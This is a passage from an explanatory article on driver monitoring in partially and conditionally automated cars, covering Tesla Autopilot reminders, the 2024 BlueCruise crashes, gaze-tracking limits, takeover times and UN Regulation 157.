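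The researchers installed their own cameras to film the driver's face, the driver's seat, the car's display and the road ahead. For every reminder, trained staff reviewed the video frame by frame, from ten seconds before it to ten seconds after, and recorded where the drivers looked, what they did with their hands and whether they were busy with something else.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles (19,571 km) on Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders, an average of one every 3.2 miles (5.1 km), or roughly every three minutes at motorway speeds. About 98% of the reminders ended at the first stage, a silent message with a flashing light.

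The NTSB describes the 3.2-mile figure as the average distance between hands-off-wheel warnings, but many of these warnings were mistaken. In 52% of the first-stage alerts where the video was clear enough to tell, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't turning it hard enough for the car to detect. The figure therefore measures how often the car failed to detect torque rather than how often drivers let go.

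Over the month, drivers got more first-stage reminders but fewer that escalated:

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and used the gaps between them to do other things. Between week 1 and week 4, the share of time around first-stage alerts that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. In both weeks, drivers took a little under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, but in week 4 they let go about a second sooner after the alert ended.

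The mistaken alerts may have contributed to this. In the first week, four out of five reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers may have concluded that holding the wheel did not prevent reminders, and so let go until the next one. The study did not test this explanation, but a capacitive wheel would prevent those mistaken alerts.

The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road for 77% of the time before a first-stage alert but only 56% during it, while the share spent looking at the display rose from 12% to 32%. The Model 3 has no instrument panel behind the steering wheel, so its messages appear on a screen in the centre of the car. The alerts lasted three seconds on average, during which a car at 70 mph travels 94 metres, and drivers' eyes mostly returned to the road afterwards. Many drivers evidently answered the reminder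 and carried on with what they were doing, since activities unrelated to driving took up 26% of the time before the alert and 23% after it.

The best evidence for the system is that drivers let fewer reminders escalate to the later stages over time. The most serious outcome, in which the car slows down and disables Autopilot for the rest of the trip, fell from nine cases in the first week to one in the fourth. However, one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 cases, so that drop may largely show one person learning. Mueller and colleagues take the results as proof that well-designed safeguards can shape behaviour, and suggest earlier alerts and faster escalation for drivers who keep disengaging.

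The results show that drivers respond to consequences. They are weaker evidence that drivers supervise the car better, because the drivers learned to satisfy a sensor that measures steering force. No comparison group drove without reminders, and Autopilot users might have become even less attentive without them. The researchers examined only the seconds around each alert, and poor light or sunglasses hid the driver's gaze in about a third of first-stage cases. A month is too short to show whether the habits lasted.

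In the later IIHS study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, one of three groups of drivers was distracted more than 30% of the time with the system on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. That share changed little over the month.

### Tesla's 2023 recall and the move to cameras

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, nearly all those it had sold there with Autopilot's steering feature. The recall followed a long investigation into crashes involving Autopilot by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. As the remedy, Tesla sent the cars a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks for drivers using the steering feature away from controlled-access motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to show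 that they were paying attention.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall was adequate, citing its own preliminary tests and crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and let drivers easily reverse it. The crashes alone do not prove that the update failed, since it could have prevented others. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to compare crash rates per mile for similar cars on comparable roads before and after the update.

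Stronger reminders also do not fix the limits of torque sensing. Tesla was already using the cabin camera alongside the wheel sensor. In 2024 it made the camera the main check on attention in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its more capable Level 2 system, and kept wheel prompts for when the camera cannot see the driver's eyes clearly.

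## What can a camera tell about a driver's attention?

A camera facing the driver can measure things that a torque sensor cannot, mainly which way the eyes point and how far the eyelids are open. Software has to infer attention from these measurements. In both fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024, the camera was working and the software rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

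### From an image to an alert

Most driver monitoring systems light the driver's face with near-infrared lamps. People cannot see this light, so the lamps can stay on at night without dazzling anyone. A filter on the camera blocks most visible light, which keeps the picture's brightness fairly steady as the car passes under streetlamps and bridges.

In each image, the software first finds the face and then landmarks on it, such as the nose, the eyelids and the corners of the eyes. It uses their arrangement to work out the head pose, or the angle of the head. It then finds the pupils and often the tiny reflections of the lamps on the front of the eyes. As an eye turns, its pupil moves relative to the reflection, so the software can work out the direction of gaze as a line from the driver's eyes into the cabin.

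The system then works out which part of the cabin the driver is looking at. Ford divided the 2022 Mach-E's cabin into zones that include the windscreen, the infotainment screen, the instrument panel, the front side windows and the footwells, according to the NTSB. Only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. A timer runs while the driver looks anywhere else, and after five seconds the car shows a warning on the instrument panel. It also sounds a chime, unless the driver is already looking at the panel.

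The Mach-E's estimate of where the driver is looking can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees. In the NTSB's test car, the driver's eyes were 36 inches (91 cm) from the lower edge of the windscreen zone, and at that distance the error amounts to 2.6 inches (6.6 cm). This hardly matters for telling the road from the central screen, but it could matter for telling the bottom of the windscreen from the top of the dashboard.

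Some glances are also harder to detect than others. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns first and the eyes follow, from "lizard" movements, in which the eyes move and the head stays still (*Driver Engagement Protocol*, 2026). Its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) gives test drivers up to 0.48 seconds to complete an owl movement but only 0.16 seconds for a lizard movement. A system that loses track of the eyes can still follow the head, but it will miss a driver who lowers only the eyes to read a phone.

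### Sunglasses, sunlight and different faces

Anything that hides the eyes can cause this problem. Euro NCAP's protocol requires a system to cope with some common obstructions and allows it to fail with others, provided that the car alerts the driver within ten seconds.

| Condition | System must keep working | Car must tell the driver if the system stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Light | From 1 lux (night) to 100,000 lux (bright daylight) | |
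| Glasses | Lenses that let through more than 70% of the camera's light | Lenses that let through less than 15% |
| Face | Beards, face masks | Thick eyelash make-up, a fringe over the eyes |
| Other | | Hats and caps, a hand at the top of the wheel |

The percentages for glasses refer to the wavelength the camera uses. Lenses that look dark to a person may let plenty of infrared through, so the driver cannot tell from the tint whether the camera will work. Lenses between 15% and 70% fall into neither group. When the driver holds the top of the wheel, their hand or arm can block a steering-column camera's view of their face.

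Drivers' faces also differ, and differences in eyelids matter most for detecting drowsiness. Software that treats only wide-open eyes as alert will classify some people as sleepy because of how their eyes normally look. Euro NCAP requires systems to work for eyelid openings from 6 to 12 mm, for drivers from age 16–18 to 80, and for all six skin types on the Fitzpatrick colour scale.

A system can work for every driver but work better for some than for others. Manufacturers supply most of the evidence, and laboratories make spot checks in which the test driver wears one randomly chosen accessory. Manufacturers must also report how often their systems detect each state they claim to detect. An average detection rate can hide a group of drivers for whom the system works badly, and it doesn't measure false alarms. The test procedure checks for these less formally, by having a test driver note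 irrelevant warnings during a drive on public roads.

### Timers and attention buffers

Software that tracks a driver's gaze needs a rule for deciding when looking away has become distraction. The simplest rule is a timer that measures how long the driver has continuously looked away from the road and resets when the driver looks ahead. The Mach-E's timer triggered an alert after five seconds, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds reset it. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance ahead for 0.2, spending 96% of the time looking away from the road without receiving an alert.

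An attention buffer takes into account a driver's recent glances as well as the current one. The best-known example is AttenD, an algorithm that Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström developed at the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. Its buffer holds up to two seconds and falls by one second for every second the driver looks away from the road. When the driver looks back, the buffer starts to rise at the same rate after a delay of 0.1 seconds, which allows for the eyes to readjust. If the buffer reaches zero, the algorithm classes the driver as distracted. Because drivers need to check the mirrors and speedometer, the buffer starts to fall only after they have looked there for a second.

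With a buffer, a short look at the road allows only a short look away. The driver in the example above would empty the buffer within two seconds and never refill it by more than a tenth of a second. But it also produces more alerts, some of them for drivers who are managing perfectly well. The refill rate is also a convention, and two seconds of looking ahead fills the buffer whether the road is empty or full of merging lorries.

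Euro NCAP defines two kinds of distraction by how long the driver looks away. A long distraction is a single look away of between three and four seconds, with the manufacturer choosing the exact threshold. A short distraction is repeated glances away that add up to ten seconds within any 30-second period, although manufacturers may propose other ways of detecting this.

The rules are less settled on how long a driver must look ahead to reset the count. The NTSB gives two seconds, citing the protocol's October 2025 version. The July 2026 version sets no fixed time and requires only that the driver look long enough to interpret the road fully. Test laboratories use the reset time the manufacturer declares.

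### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

The San Antonio crash shows how much the choice of rule matters. The Ford driver was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station, at night and in sparse traffic. The driver monitoring system saved five gaze readings a second for the five seconds before he hit the stationary Honda.

The table shows the sequence and what Ford's timer and a two-second buffer like AttenD's would have read at the end of each look, assuming the timer started at zero and the buffer started full.

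| Where he looked | Duration | Ford's timer | Two-second buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 0.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.9 s |
| Console | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | Empty |
| Road | 0.4 s | 0 | 0.3 s |
| Console | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | Empty |
| Road | 0.2 s | 0 | 0.1 s |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the console. The timer never got close to five seconds, so no alert came. The system's separate assessment, based on the pattern of his glances over time, also rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Judged one at a time, the glances look harmless, because each was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for looking at built-in screens.

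The NTSB's report gives two different totals for the three forward looks. The figures in its analysis add up to one second, but an earlier passage puts the total at no more than 0.4 seconds. The longest single look lasted 0.4 seconds, so the earlier figure is probably the length of that look, not the total.

Even a full second was very little time when split three ways. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which viewers could spot sudden hazards in road footage lasting a quarter to half a second. But half of those clips contained a hazard, so the viewers were expecting one. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, which is still more often than drivers meet a stopped car on a quiet motorway, viewers missed 57% of the hazards.

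### Would a stricter rule have helped?

It was already late when those five seconds began. With a full buffer, AttenD would have classified the driver as distracted 2.3 seconds before impact. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB also cites, drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. At that speed of response, the driver would have had about a third of a second left to brake or steer.

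An earlier warning would have been more useful. Ford's wireless data show that the Mach-E alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again eight seconds before it. Each alert meant that he had been looking away for at least five seconds, or at least eight if he had been looking at the instrument panel. The comparison of the rules below assumes that the second glance had lasted five seconds when the alert came.

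| Rule | Warning during the last long glance | Warning in the final five seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: 5 s in one glance | 8 s before impact (this happened) | None |
| Euro NCAP: 3–4 s in one glance | 9–10 s before impact | None |
| Euro NCAP: 10 s of glances within 30 s | 8 s before impact, if nothing had reset the count | Uncertain |
| AttenD: two-second buffer runs dry | 11 s before impact or earlier | 2.3 s before impact or earlier |

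The NTSB considers the accumulated rule the most relevant, and it estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. It adds the final four seconds to the five or eight seconds before each alert. But the first alert came 29 seconds before the crash, so nearly all of the glance that triggered it happened before the 30-second period began. Based on the recorded glances, he looked away for at least 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds. The total of 14 to 20 seconds is correct for the last 34 to 37 seconds.

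That still meets the ten-second threshold, but only if the count was not reset. A single two-second look at the road during the roughly 16 seconds between the first alert and the next long glance would have reset it. The long glance would then have added five seconds and the final sequence four, bringing the count to nine seconds on impact, plus any time he spent looking away in the three seconds between the second alert and the detailed recording. The stricter European rule would quite possibly have produced no extra warning.

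Another reason for doubt is that the driver failed to notice the Honda even though the alert worked as Ford designed it. He had a clear line of sight to the Honda for about 400 metres (1,300 feet), or 12 seconds. When the second alert sounded, it was in view about 270 metres ahead. He must have looked up, because his car would otherwise have stepped up its alerts, but within three seconds he was looking at the console again. He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

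An earlier alert would have given him a few more seconds, but a rule requiring a longer look before the alert cleared might have done more. Euro NCAP, however, allows manufacturers to suppress distraction warnings for the rest of the journey once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car also adjusts its safety systems to the driver's state.

The car can also use the camera to adjust its safety systems, which doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything. When the driver looks away, the car makes its forward collision warning or emergency braking more sensitive, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 75 mph, the car travels nearly seven metres in that time. The adjustment could not have helped in the San Antonio crash if the car still failed to recognise the Honda as a hazard.

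### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

In the Philadelphia crash, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph (117 km/h) in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The driver neither braked nor steered. The system had recorded her gaze as on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence, so a better timer would have made no difference during that time.

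At the driver's speed, the bend in the road gave her a clear view of the Elantra for about five seconds. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash and could have hidden the stopped vehicles. Her lack of response is therefore weaker evidence of inattention than the San Antonio driver's.

The stronger evidence is a single image of the driver that the camera took two seconds before impact. She was sitting upright with both eyes open. At the top edge of the frame, her left hand held a dark object with a straight lower edge, with her thumb wrapped round it. From the position of her arms, the NTSB worked out that the object was at the top of the steering wheel, and concluded that she was probably using a phone.

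Investigators then put a driver of their own in another Mach-E, in the same posture, and asked him to look at several points with and without a phone in his hands. They noted which zone the system chose each time:

| Where the test driver looked | Zone the system chose |
|---|---|
| Markers low on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instrument panel (one result alternated with windscreen) |
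| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instrument panel |
| Phone at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways | Windscreen |

The gaze tracking was accurate enough to distinguish the windscreen from the dashboard almost every time, even though the markers were only a few inches apart. It failed with the phone because a phone standing on top of the wheel is between the driver's eyes and the road. The line of gaze passes through the phone and then the windscreen, and the software could not determine where along that line the driver was focusing. The camera was on the steering column, pointing at the driver's face, so it could not see the phone either.

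This was one driver in one car, but the geometry applies to any system that uses gaze direction alone. In theory, the eyes do show how far away the driver is looking, because they turn inwards to look at something close. For a phone 70 cm away, the two lines of sight meet at an angle of about five degrees, which is hard to measure reliably with gaze errors of up to 4.1 degrees. A second camera higher in the cabin, which could see the driver's hands, seems more promising.

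Euro NCAP tests for phones in the driver's lap, on the dashboard and at several places around the wheel. The NTSB contrasts this with Ford's system, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because the test for a phone held up against the windscreen covers only positions to the left or right of the central area directly in front of the driver. A car could pass that test and still miss a phone held where the Philadelphia driver probably held hers.

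The driver was impaired as well as distracted, and the NTSB attributed her impairment to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. The case was pending in March 2026, with no trial date (Spotlight PA, 2026).

### Eyes on the hazard

Even a camera that could show exactly what the driver was looking at would not show whether the driver was going to act. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The participants supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After about half an hour, the vehicle in front pulled out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did nothing to avoid.

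Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, which is all that a driver monitoring system can enforce. Yet 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, despite clear instructions about the system's limits. They had expected the car to deal with the object.

The same share of drivers might not crash on a public road, because people on a test track may assume that the organisers would not let them come to harm, and hitting a bag is not like hitting a car. But the result does not depend on the exact share, because these drivers met every condition that a camera and a torque sensor can check, and even a perfect version of either would have rated them as ready.

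They failed to understand the situation, and the direction of a driver's eyes shows almost nothing about that. The only clear sign is a missing response, such as not moving a foot to the brake, and by then there may be a second or two left.

### Drowsiness, alcohol and daydreaming

Sleep is the easiest to detect of the states that gaze direction cannot reveal, because the eyes close. Euro NCAP counts a closure of one to two seconds as a microsleep and three seconds or more as sleep. By the time a system detects a microsleep, the driver has already stopped watching the road.

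Drowsiness comes before sleep and is harder to identify. A common measure is PERCLOS, the percentage of time over a minute or so that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupils. Euro NCAP asks systems to recognise drowsiness by the time a driver would score above 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). Camera systems are therefore judged against people's own ratings of their sleepiness, which are not very accurate.

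Eyelids can also mislead, because lowered eyes look much like closing ones. In one image the San Antonio system took two seconds before impact, the driver's left eye looked closed and his right eye half open, as if he could have been falling asleep. According to the gaze record, he was looking at the console at that moment, and the NTSB found no sign that he was tired. Software can usually tell the difference by following the eyes over many images, though glasses, which he was wearing, make this harder.

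Alcohol changes how people move their eyes, blink and steer, but so do tiredness, illness and age, so no single visible sign identifies it. Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Driver Vehicle and Environment Interaction*, had 30 people drive a simulator sober and after drinking, and trained software to tell the difference using a driver monitoring camera. Given one sample of driving from each condition, the software would correctly pick the one recorded after drinking about 88% of the time. When one sample came from a driver above a blood alcohol level of 0.05 g/dL and the other from a driver below it, it would pick correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

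Those results are encouraging for research but not nearly accurate enough for use in a car. Most trips are sober, so even rare mistakes add up. A system with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag a sober commuter who makes 500 trips a year about five times, and drivers would be unlikely to accept that if the car wouldn't start. Lowering the false alarm rate means missing more drunk drivers. More mistakes would be acceptable if the car only braked a little earlier when the system detected signs of drinking.

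Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has given credit for detecting alcohol and drugs. It has no standard test for this and relies on the manufacturer to explain how the system works. It also allows the system up to ten minutes at 50 km/h (31 mph) or more to learn how the person is driving. The Philadelphia crash came in the 16th minute of the trip, so such a system might just have had time to react, but it might not have time on a short drive home from a bar.

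The protocol has no category for mind-wandering. Experiments have repeatedly found that drivers who are deep in thought look more at the middle of the road ahead and check their mirrors less. Any rule that treats looking at the windscreen as attention will therefore score them higher than a careful driver who keeps looking around.

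## How long does a takeover need, and what if the driver does not respond?

A warning helps only if the driver still has time to act on it. The driver has to notice the alert or the hazard, look at the road, work out what is happening, choose between braking and steering, and then do it. After the driver takes over from a long stretch of automation, steering can stay uneven for tens of seconds.

### Hands first, understanding later

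These steps overlap, and a driver can grab the wheel while still looking for the reason for the alert. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It cites findings that the time drivers need to get ready to use the controls hardly changes between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The review therefore measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as a steering angle of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than 10% of the way.

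Even a deliberate input shows only that the driver has acted. A driver who brakes hard because a chime sounded has a very short takeover time but may not know that a lorry is close behind. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, note that in several experiments drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but hazardously, with severe braking or steering. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites earlier research in which drivers' understanding of the situation affected the quality of a takeover as well as its speed.

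Drivers don't always get their hands back to the wheel quickly, though. In another experiment by Zhang's group, drivers needed more time to move their arms from a task to the controls than to perceive and process the request, so a driver holding a tablet has an extra delay. The drivers may still not have understood the traffic before they touched the wheel, because that is much harder than recognising a request.

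### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. In that time, a car at 70 mph (113 km/h) travels 85 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures variation between conditions rather than between individual drivers.

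The longest average takeover time, about 20 seconds, came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. They took that long because they had time to spare, which people use to check the mirrors or adjust the seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so.

To isolate what lengthens a takeover, they also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment:

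| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Visual request only, instead of sound or vibration* | +1.4 s |
| Longer time available | +1.4 s |
| Holding a device | +1.3 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.2 s |
| First takeover instead of second | +1.0 s |
| No request at all | +0.6 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.5 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.3 s |

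*Five or fewer experiments.

The effect of holding a device appeared in all three of their analyses, and they recommend that drivers not use handheld devices where a takeover could be urgent. Age had no consistent effect.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned motorway exit. They asked 26 drivers either to read a newspaper or to monitor the automation until the car asked them to resume control. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. Takeover times across the experiment ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the summary in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*.

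Eriksson and Stanton also reviewed 25 earlier studies, most of which tested urgent takeovers. When drivers had three seconds before the car reached its limit, they took 1.14 seconds on average, and when they had seven, they took 3.04. In both cases they used a little under half of the available time. An average takeover time therefore depends as much on the deadline the experimenter chose as on the drivers.

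Nearly all of this work took place in simulators, and only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Participants also tend to know that a takeover request is coming. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), an experiment at Delft University of Technology, drivers practised for ten minutes, and each request then came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. Such short periods of automation can't reproduce the state of a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour.

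Takeover times from real cars are not always longer. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. If most of the drivers were professional testers, whose job is to expect trouble, that average is a poor guide to how quickly ordinary owners would take over.

### Planning for the slowest drivers

A carmaker that allowed 2.72 seconds for a takeover would leave a large share of drivers without enough time. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take far longer. These slow drivers matter most for safety, because a driver who is a second too late may crash, while one with five seconds to spare gains little from being a second faster. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the range of takeover times, not just the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

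Suppose a group of drivers has takeover times that follow a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. These numbers are made up but plausible.

| Time allowed | Drivers who have not yet responded |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 41% |
| 5 s | 9% |
| 7 s | 2% |
| 10 s | 0.3% |
| 15 s | 0.01% |

Giving drivers ten seconds instead of three prevents nearly all of the failures, but the remaining 0.3% is still about 270 in every 100,000 takeovers. The true failure rate is probably higher, because this distribution doesn't describe drivers who have fallen asleep, and Zhang and colleagues point out that published averages leave out participants who never responded. For these reasons they decline to recommend a safe time for general use.

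Giving drivers more time also has drawbacks. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an experiment by Sanghavi and colleagues in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Tan and Zhang found that drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. Liang and colleagues argue that beyond some point extra time makes takeovers worse, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer.

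That could work well for a motorway exit, which is on the car's map. For an obstacle, the range of the sensors limits how much notice the car can give. To give ten seconds' notice at 130 km/h (81 mph), the car must recognise the obstacle from 360 metres away, however well it predicts the driver's response.

### Takeovers the car does not request

All of this assumes that the car detects when it needs help. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes takeovers initiated by the automation from those initiated by the driver, and divides the latter into optional and mandatory ones. A driver might make an optional takeover because they feel like steering, but must make a mandatory one to avoid a crash, without any request from the car.

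An emergency at Level 2 normally requires a mandatory, driver-initiated takeover, in which the driver must act without a request from the car. Most research has instead studied takeovers that the car requests. Of the 520 conditions in the meta-analysis, 458 involved Level 3 or higher, and only 34 had no takeover request. Even in those 34, the researchers knew when the critical event began and could measure the driver's response from that moment. On the road, the available time starts running when a hazard becomes visible, and a distracted driver can use it all up before noticing the hazard.

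Lu and colleagues classify driving by what drivers actually do rather than what the rules expect, so a driver who is reading is in the same state at Level 2 as at Level 3. But a Level 3 car has to detect a hazard itself, while at Level 2 it may be that neither the driver nor the car detects it.

An attention reminder carries much less information than a takeover request, though the two can easily look alike. Eight seconds before the San Antonio crash, an alert prompted the driver to look at the road. The system was responding to his gaze, so the alert did not warn him of the stationary Honda ahead, and he still had to find it himself after looking up.

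Some cars do request a takeover at their limits but leave almost no time for it. In road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car issued its request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in the meta-analysis, so a driver who was waiting for the request would have been too late in either car.

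### What BlueCruise does when nobody looks up

Escalation is the sequence of stronger alerts and interventions that follows when a driver does not respond. The NTSB describes the sequence in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which starts when the camera's glance timer runs out:

| Driver's behaviour | Response of the car |
|---|---|
| Looks away for 5 seconds | Shows a message on the instrument panel and sounds a chime, but leaves out the chime if the driver is looking at the panel |
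| Keeps looking at the panel for 3 more seconds | Adds the chime |
| Still does not look ahead | Adds continuous sound and vibration |
| Still does not look ahead | Brakes to 10 km/h (6 mph) or to a complete stop |

The car slows to 10 km/h if it detects the lane markings and there is no vehicle ahead, and stops if it cannot detect the markings. At 75 mph (120 km/h), it travels about 170 metres before the first alert. If that alert is silent, the car travels another 100 metres before the chime.

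The silent alert makes some sense because the message appears where the driver is already looking, but a driver absorbed in a different part of the panel could miss it. The NTSB recommended that Ford's alerts engage more than one sense from the first alert onwards, at intervals that minimize the time the driver's eyes are off the road. Mehrotra, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Machine Interfaces and Vehicle Automation*, reviewed 96 papers and found alerts that combine senses useful and effective. They also warn that drivers may ignore an alert or switch the system off if it is too startling or irritating.

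Escalation suits a driver who has collapsed, because the driver will not look up, so the car will go through every step and eventually slow down. But a distracted driver who looks up at every chime never triggers the later steps.

### Locking drivers out

A lockout is for drivers who are awake but keep failing to respond. The car disables the automation for the rest of the trip or longer, which gives drivers who want to keep using it a reason to answer the early alerts. Under Tesla's 2016 software update, for example, a driver who ignored three warnings within an hour lost Autopilot's steering until the car was parked.

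Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) set out the IIHS's design recommendations for Level 2 systems in *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*. They call for attention reminders that escalate through several senses, countermeasures for drivers who persistently ignore them, and features that keep drivers involved before any reminder becomes necessary. They also say the system should work only in the conditions it was designed for. They want carmakers to adopt the recommendations together, because adopting only some could make disengagement more dangerous.

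That might happen with lockouts. If a car with a poor torque sensor locked drivers out after a few reminders, it would also lock out people who were holding the wheel and watching the road. They might learn to tug the wheel more often, which would prevent the reminders without improving their attention.

If the lockout counts only alerts that the driver fails to answer, a driver who responds promptly can be distracted all day without being locked out. The San Antonio driver received two gaze alerts within about 21 seconds and evidently looked up both times. Counting every alert would catch this pattern sooner, but it would require a camera that made few mistakes.

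A lockout can also create the emergency it is meant to prevent, if it switches off the automated steering while the driver is still looking away. The car should keep control until the driver has taken over or the car has stopped, and only then lock the driver out of the automation.

### Stopping in a live lane

Automatic stopping protects the people ahead of the car but endangers its occupants and the people behind. A car that stops in a motorway lane at night is in the same position as the vehicles the two Fords hit. Even attentive drivers can crash when they come upon stopped cars. In Philadelphia, just before the Ford arrived, the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved round the stopped cars, lost control and hit the roadside barriers.

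Slowing to 10 km/h instead of stopping hardly helps a driver coming up from behind. At 70 mph, that driver would close a 300-metre gap in 10.5 seconds, compared with 9.6 seconds if the car ahead had stopped. Slowing might help the other driver's cruise control more, because a restriction like the Mach-E's on stationary vehicles could then not apply, provided the sensors detect that the car ahead is moving.

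The alternative is to let a Level 2 car carry on unsupervised. At 75 mph it would cover two kilometres every minute and might not brake for a stopped vehicle. If the driver is unconscious, slowing down is clearly better, especially with hazard lights on and a call for help. The case for slowing down is weaker if the driver is alert and the camera has made a mistake, because the car then creates a hazard for no reason. A longer escalation gives an alert driver more chances to correct the mistake, but it also lets the car travel further if the driver is unconscious.

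A hard shoulder is usually a safer place to stop than a traffic lane, but the car must change lanes without help to reach it. The car needs a good view to the side and rear, and the road must have a shoulder. Some recent cars can move towards the slow lane or the shoulder before stopping, while simpler systems stop in their current lane.

### Ten seconds at Level 3

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems, sets out how a Level 3 car should handle takeovers and unresponsive drivers on a motorway. It took effect in January 2021 with a maximum speed of 60 km/h (37 mph). An amended version has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes since January 2023.

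The driver may look away but must remain available. The car checks that the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, and it must detect at least two separate signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of the controls. If it does not, it warns the driver. If the driver does not respond within 15 seconds, the car must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request.

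The car also issues a transition demand when it reaches the limits of what it can handle. Within four seconds, the demand must become more urgent and include a warning that the driver can feel. If the driver responds only by taking hold of the wheel, the car hands over control only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting a gaze towards the road or the mirrors. This addresses, as far as a camera can, the problem of drivers taking the wheel before they understand the situation.

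If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the takeover demand before beginning the manoeuvre, except after a severe fault.

| Speed | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
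| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | About 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | About 520 m |

The car has to keep driving safely for those ten seconds, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or swerve on its own. In the made-up group of drivers above, 0.3% would still not have responded after ten seconds. At Level 3 those drivers' cars come to a stop, which is sometimes dangerous, but the drivers don't have to prevent a crash that the car has failed to notice.

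The availability checks are much looser than a Level 2 gaze timer. A driver who passed out just after satisfying them could travel for 30 seconds before the warning, 15 more before the takeover demand and another 10 before the car began to slow. This is acceptable only because the car is responsible for detecting hazards during those 55 seconds. Higher speeds also make the final stop riskier, because other drivers are far less likely to expect a stopped car on an open motorway than in a 60 km/h traffic jam.

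### Which Level 3 cars are on sale?

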